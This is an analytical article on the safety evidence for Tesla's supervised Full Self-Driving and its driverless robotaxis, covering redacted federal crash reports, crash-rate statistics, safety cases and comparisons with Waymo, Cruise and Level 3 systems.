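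In all four reports, Tesla marked the system as "Verified Engaged" but redacted the description of the crash, the software version and whether the car was within the system's approved operating area. Readers need the version to tell whether the car was using Full Self-Driving or the simpler Autopilot, and the description to tell what the system or the driver did. As in the Texas house crash, knowing that the system was engaged is not enough to establish the cause.

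In two earlier crashes, both in October 2025, a Tesla in Florida and another in Arizona stopped completely in a freeway lane, and other vehicles hit them. Both Tesla drivers died. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that Tesla verified that the system was engaged in both crashes and redacted the same three fields.

The cars may have braked for something that was not there, which would be a failure to perceive the road. Or they may have stopped because the driver had stopped responding, as the system is supposed to do, which would be a dangerous form of fallback. The two problems would need different remedies. Both cars were 2020 models, too old for Hardware 4, so the comparison in Tesla's filing does not cover crashes like these.

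Tesla told NHTSA that publishing the details would harm it financially, according to 快科技's *4起致命事故、至少7人丧生！特斯拉辅助驾驶单月236起事故创纪录* (2026). General Motors did not redact the descriptions in its Super Cruise reports. A software version might interest competitors, but a plain description of a left turn probably would not. The senators asked why NHTSA accepts the redactions, since its chief counsel can decide whether information is confidential.

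The federal form also undercounts deaths because each report records only the most serious injury to one person. The Maryland crash killed three people but appears as one death. Adding up the reports therefore gives the number of fatal crashes rather than the number of deaths.

*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three more cases in November from the most recent filings, again with redacted records. Each case deserves investigation, but we can't calculate a death rate from them without the mileage for each system.

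### Is the system getting better or worse?

Between 2024 and 2025, the rate of major collisions with Full Self-Driving fell by about 40% on each type of road except highways, according to Tesla's filing. Only the fall on urban collector roads was statistically significant. The highway rate rose by 17%, which could easily be chance, since the 2024 figure is based on 29 collisions.

The figures for 2026 are less favourable. In February Tesla reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. By July the US figure was 5.5 million miles per major collision, but Motorhead writes that the distance between collisions has since shortened, even in Tesla's own reports. In the federal data, Tesla crashes in which driver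 assistance was on and an airbag deployed rose to 950 in the first nine months of 2026, 2.7 times as many as a year earlier.

Some of the decline may come from the mix of roads, which also makes Tesla's headline claim look better. Non-highway roads made up 36% of the system's miles in Tesla's November 2025 report and 42% in its October 2026 report. At the 2025 rates in the filing, that shift alone would raise the overall collision rate by about 7%. The federal count also includes Autopilot crashes, but Tesla's safety report gives mileage only for Full Self-Driving, so dividing the federal count by that mileage overstates the collision rate.

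A crash rate that worsened by more than 7% would need another explanation, such as worse software, less attentive drivers or use in harder conditions. Separate rates for each type of road and each software version would help narrow down the cause.

### Data that would settle the question

The senators want NHTSA to require every company to report mileage, fleet size, crash severity, road type and operating conditions. NHTSA describes its reporting order as an early-warning tool for defects, not a way to compare companies. That description is fair, but it means the public has to rely on manufacturers for the comparison.

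The most useful additions would be:

- **Miles with the system on and off**, by road type, weather, hour and software version, for the same cars and owners.
- **Crash counts with both windows**, five and 30 seconds, and with police or insurance records to find crashes that telemetry missed.
- **Unredacted descriptions** of serious crashes, with personal details removed.
- **Results by length of ownership**, to show whether crashes become more common as drivers get used to the system.

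These data would reduce the selection problem but not remove it, because no record includes every reason drivers have for switching a system on. A randomised trial would remove it. Tesla could offer a year's free subscription to owners chosen at random and count all major collisions in their cars and in those of a similar group not given the offer, whether or not the system was on.

Suppose each group has 100,000 cars that drive 12,000 miles a year. At the manual rate of 0.51 per million miles, the group without the offer would have about 610 major collisions in a year. The other group would have about 520 if it used the system for 30% of its miles and the system halved the rate on those miles. A trial of this size would have about a three in four chance of detecting the difference. Tesla had 1.48 million subscribers in July 2026, so the number of cars would not be an obstacle.

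## How to judge a claim that a supervised system can drive alone

The crash record of a supervised car includes only the mistakes that neither the system nor the driver corrected. A company that wants to remove the driver needs to know how many dangerous mistakes the system makes in total.

### The same record from very different systems

Suppose a system makes one error every 1,000 miles that would cause a crash unless the driver stepped in, and the driver catches 999 of every 1,000 such errors. Together they crash once in a million miles. Without the driver, the car crashes once in 1,000 miles, or about once a month at 30 miles a day.

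crashes per mile with a driver = e × m

crashes per mile without a driver = e

Here e is the number of crash-bound errors per mile, and m is the share of them that the driver misses.

| Miles per crash-bound error | Share the driver catches | Miles per crash with the driver | Miles per crash without the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 100,000 | 1,000 |
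| 10,000 | 99% | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 100 million | 100,000 |
| 1 million | None | 1 million | 1 million |

Four of the six rows show the same supervised record, one crash in a million miles. That is about a quarter of the average human driver's crash rate in the IIHS cities. Without a driver, those four systems would have crash rates ranging from a quarter of that average to 250 times that average.

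Tesla's filing for European approval reports 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion supervised miles, or one every 5 million miles. If drivers caught 99 of every 100 errors that would have caused a major collision, the system alone would have one every 50,000 miles. It would do as well as people driving Teslas by hand on the same mix of roads only if drivers caught no more than about half of these errors. If other road users caused half the collisions, that limit rises to about two thirds. The share that drivers actually caught can't be worked out from Tesla's collision figures, so the system could be ready to drive alone or far from ready.

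### Evidence that would support removing the driver

The most useful figure is the number of crashes the system would have had if nobody had intervened. Suppose a test fleet has 2 crashes and 400 driver takeovers in a million miles. Engineers rerun each takeover in a simulator without the driver's action, and 18 of them end in a crash. Adding the 2 actual crashes gives a rate of 20 per million miles. If the simulator misses four of every ten crashes that would really have happened, the 18 becomes 30 and the rate rises to 32.

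By the rule of three, a company that wants to show fewer than one crash per million miles needs 3 million miles on one software version without a real or simulated crash. In their crash study, Teoh and colleagues counted the automation as driving if a supervisor took over only to avoid an imminent collision and the car crashed anyway.

Those miles must come from the operational design domain where the company wants to run without a driver. A million miles on motorways provide little evidence that the system can drive alone in a city at night.

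Fallback needs separate tests because records of supervised driving contain almost no examples of it. When a camera fails or a road is closed, the driver takes over, so nobody learns what the car would have done alone. Engineers have to cause failures on purpose, at different speeds and in awkward places, and check where the car stops.

A safety case brings this evidence together. UL 4600, a standard that the safety organisation UL first published in 2020, describes what such a case should contain for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires the company to state its safety claims, connect each one to evidence, and have an independent assessor check the case. It does not set a pass mark or prescribe particular sensors or tests.

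In a safety case, a company might claim that its car gives way to cyclists when it turns left. The argument may depend on the car detecting cyclists at least 40 metres away, with test results as evidence. The company also needs a measurement that could prove the claim wrong, such as how often cars in service first detect a cyclist at less than 40 metres. If that happens more often than the company assumed, it has to revise the safety case. Because the company writes the safety case itself, the case's value depends on how willing the company is to look for contrary evidence.

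Staff should leave in stages, because each person may have been correcting errors that nobody recorded.

| Where the person is | What the person can do | What crash-free miles show |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | Steer and brake at once | The system and the driver are safe together |
| Passenger seat | Stop the car, if it has a control for this | The system needs less help, but may still need some |
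| Following car | Retrieve the car, and perhaps stop it remotely | The system copes alone only if the follower cannot stop it |
| Remote desk with driving controls | Move a slow or stopped car | The system copes in moving traffic, but perhaps not when stuck |
| Remote desk, advice only | Answer the car's questions | The system drives alone but may depend on good advice |

Even the first stage carries risk. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone.

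### How Tesla removed its staff

Tesla's Austin service opened in June 2025 as a pilot for invited riders, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. An employee called a safety monitor rode in the front passenger seat. A month later, in *‘Elon is gambling’*, Hetzner (2025) cited a near-accident in which a car drove towards an oncoming train as a sign that the service still needed people on board.

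Tesla started taking the safety monitors out of its robotaxis on 22 January 2026. In a video of one early ride, a second Tesla appears to follow the robotaxi. Find Way's *Elon Musk claims Tesla robotaxis are now driving without safety monitors* (2026) points out that the company may have just moved the monitor to another car. A following car is a reasonable intermediate stage, but Tesla's official account called the ride "full unsupervised".

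Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) dates the first unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston to April. In early June, Tesla said unsupervised cars were available throughout its Austin area, according to the Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi takes a big step toward Elon Musk's ultimate vision*. Kothari writes in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that by November the service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida, as well as the San Francisco Bay Area, where a driver still supervises each car.

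This order of steps is sensible. To judge whether the timing was right, outsiders would need to know how often the monitors intervened before they left, and what would have happened without those interventions.

### The driverless crash record so far

Motorhead counts 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal reports from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with monitors on board and 24 without. The cars without monitors had covered nearly 2 million miles by then, so they had about 12 reported crashes per million miles, with an interval from 8 to 18.

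Waymo's driverless cars had 7.4 crashes per million miles in the IIHS study, before the researchers judged severity. Tesla's rate looks worse, even though the current rules exempt some minor crashes that Waymo had to report. But neither rate is comparable with the human rate of 4.06, which counts only crashes reported to the police. If 22% of Tesla's driverless crashes were serious enough to report to the police, as in the whole IIHS sample, its rate would be about 2.6. If half were, it would be 6. The count therefore isn't enough to support Motorhead's headline that the robotaxis have become "less safe than humans".

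Motorhead also describes a surge in driverless crashes, from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but mileage rose faster. In July Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026). It announced its millionth mile on 3 September, according to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026). The crash rate was roughly 24 per million miles up to July and 9 per million in the next two months. The periods do not match exactly and the counts are small, but they give no sign that the rate is rising. However, the federal reports show that Tesla does not count some crashes as "notable".

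Tesla's own safety report for the service covers 22 January to 18 October. It lists no injuries caused, no airbags deployed and no pedestrians or cyclists hit, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on the shareholder meeting. The airbag figure is the most encouraging. At the rate for human drivers in Waymo's five cities, 2 million miles would produce about three deployments on average, with a 4% chance of none. But Tesla's routes may be easier than those used to calculate the human rate.

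The injury figure is less clear. In September a Model Y robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph near a work zone, and a rider later claimed to have sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces the federal report, which classes the injury as minor with hospitalisation. Tesla may dispute the rider's claim or may not believe its car caused the injury. Either way, a count of injuries "caused" is not comparable with human injury rates.

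On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether these included supervised miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars would each have to drive about 130 miles a day to go from 2 million driverless miles to 10 million in two months. This is possible for a taxi, but the 10 million figure shouldn't be used to calculate a driverless crash rate until Tesla reports supervised and driverless miles separately.

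### Crashes with a remote driver

A remote employee was driving the robotaxi in five of the 43 crashes. Three of these happened after the monitors began to leave. According to four of the narratives, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the employee took control. Walford reported in July that one Tesla crash was formally classified as a remote-operator collision, but Motorhead found two reports in which Tesla had not marked a remote operator in the relevant field. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox contain no case of a remote person driving.

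Tesla's system could still qualify as Level 4 despite these crashes, because stopping is an acceptable fallback and someone has to move a stuck car. But the person who moves it can cause a new crash, so both the stop and the recovery need testing. Tesla labelled the system "verified engaged" in all five reports, although a human was driving. Miles driven remotely should not count as unsupervised, and a useful safety report would state how often remote driving occurs.

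### The Cybercab and the regulator

On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. The Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit query the same day. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), NHTSA asks what data Tesla relied on when it certified that the car meets all applicable federal standards, and how much the certification depended on treating some standards as inapplicable.

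Tesla self-certified its Cybercab, while Zoox petitioned NHTSA over its robotaxi and received approval in July, according to Stan (2026) in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. Self-certification is the normal American procedure, and NHTSA's audit query is not a finding against Tesla. The query concerns the vehicle's equipment more than its driving, so a good result for Tesla would not show that the software is safe.

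For the school-zone petition, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports and no crashes, and the petitioner supplied links to three videos. This is weak evidence of how often the cars speed. But the fault would matter more in a driverless car, even if it were equally common, because a robotaxi passenger can't slow the car outside a school as a supervising driver can.

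The Cybercab crashed eight times in about two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of the crashes happened in driverless service, at no more than about 8 km/h. Both crashes with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver, so the total of eight includes both driverless service and testing.

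Dividing by the number of cars would not help either, because NHTSA's figures are rough estimates of how many vehicles an inquiry might concern and do not show how many carry passengers on a given day. NHTSA estimates 1,000 vehicles in the Cybercab query and also 1,000 in the petition, which covers Model Y robotaxis as well.

### Can one system serve both uses?

Tesla says its robotaxi and customer software share most of their architecture, according to Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a transcript and summary of an earnings call. If so, customers' cars can encounter rare problems that a small test fleet would miss, and improvements made for the robotaxis can reach customers.

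The driverless miles also support Tesla's case. A system that made an error leading to a crash every 1,000 miles would have crashed about 2,000 times in 2 million miles, while Tesla's cars crashed 24 times. On its chosen streets, the robotaxi software is far better than the first system in the table at the start of this section.

The robotaxis' results may not carry over to a customer's car. The robotaxis use a modified version of the software. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that they keep to small zones and low-speed routes and largely avoid highways. Former labellers described intensive training on particular Austin streets, and remote staff can move a stuck car. An owner in another city has none of these advantages. The shared architecture makes the transfer plausible, but each new place and each type of car still needs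 its own evidence, including evidence about the car's backup steering and braking.

### How Waymo and Cruise removed the driver

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, with trained drivers at the wheel. It concentrated its first driverless service on part of the Phoenix area, where its cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. The company started small again in each new city, with 70,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in 2022 and 140,000 in Los Angeles in 2023, according to figures Teoh and colleagues cite.

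EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo logged more than 13 million test miles in California before it received its commercial driverless permit there, while Tesla has logged 562 since 2016. These figures exaggerate the difference in experience, because California's rules do not count Tesla's supervised miles as testing, but they fairly measure how much driving each company has done under the state's test programme.

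Waymo's slow approach has produced a crash rate well below the human average, but it did not prevent the trouble with freeway construction zones.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, also tested with drivers before removing them, and had permits for a driverless service in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres.

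Pulling over is usually a good fallback. In this crash it probably made the injuries worse, so fallback tests must include cases where the normal response is wrong. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month and said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operation nationwide, and General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024. The crash was rare, but when a company does not give regulators a full account, the rest of its safety evidence is hard to trust.

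### Level 3 cars for private owners

A few carmakers have let private owners stop watching the road, under much narrower conditions than those of a supervised city-driving system.

| System | Start | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | Japan, 2021; 100 leased cars | Congested motorways, up to 50 km/h |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | Germany, 2022; later California and Nevada | Suitable motorways behind another vehicle; at first 60 km/h in Germany, later 95 km/h; 40 mph in the US |
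| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Germany, 2024 | Motorway traffic, up to 60 km/h, including at night |

Within these limits, the makers promised that drivers could do something else, such as watch a film on the car's screen, as long as they stayed ready to take over. The UN rules for these systems give the driver at least 10 seconds to respond in ordinary cases before the car starts an emergency stop. To keep driving safely for that long, the cars needed extra sensors and backup systems as well as software.

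Systems that take full responsibility for driving have proved hard to sell. Honda ended production of the car that had its system. Because of low demand and high costs, Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class it presented in January 2026 and gave priority to supervised driving. BMW also planned to drop its system from the revised 7 Series. A private buyer may therefore have to look for an older car, and should ask the maker whether the function is still available in that country. These withdrawals were commercial decisions and are not evidence that the systems were unsafe. They show that a car that can make a whole trip under supervision may be easier to sell than one that takes full responsibility in a traffic jam.

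### When autonomy is "a software update away"

Musk told investors on an earnings call, transcribed by AlphaStreet, that Tesla has millions of cars on the road that "with a software update become full self-driving cars", but this is no longer the plan for many of them. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, he said that Hardware 3, the computer Tesla introduced in 2019, has one-eighth of the effective memory bandwidth of its successor. According to *Tesla HW3* (Schock, 2026), this rules out unsupervised driving on the older computer, and its owners can expect a discount or a transfer of their software package.

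Tesla's target for newer cars is the second quarter of 2027. Lambert reports that owners would at first add their cars to Tesla's managed robotaxi fleet, so the cars would drive alone only in the fleet's service areas. Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, reports that Musk was "99% confident" at the meeting that unsupervised driving would work everywhere on Earth in 2027. In July 2025, Musk expected autonomous rides to reach about half the US population by the end of that year, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026). At the end of 2025, the Austin cars still had monitors on board.

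Tesla plans to sell a few Cybercabs to private buyers in December 2026. The car has no steering wheel, so an owner could not drive it out of the way if it got stuck. Tesla's staff currently move stuck cars remotely, and the software that would let an owner do so is unfinished, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

Anyone who hears that a supervised car will soon drive alone can ask:

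- Which cars will get the update, and do they have the computer, sensors and backup systems it needs?
- On which roads, at what speeds and in what weather will the driver be allowed to stop watching?
- How many crash-bound errors did this version make per million miles there, counted as if nobody had intervened?
- What does the car do in the situations where drivers used to take over, and who moves it afterwards?
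- Who outside the company has examined the safety case?
- Which staff can still stop or steer the car, and how often do they?
- Will the company accept responsibility for the driving in writing, and from what date?
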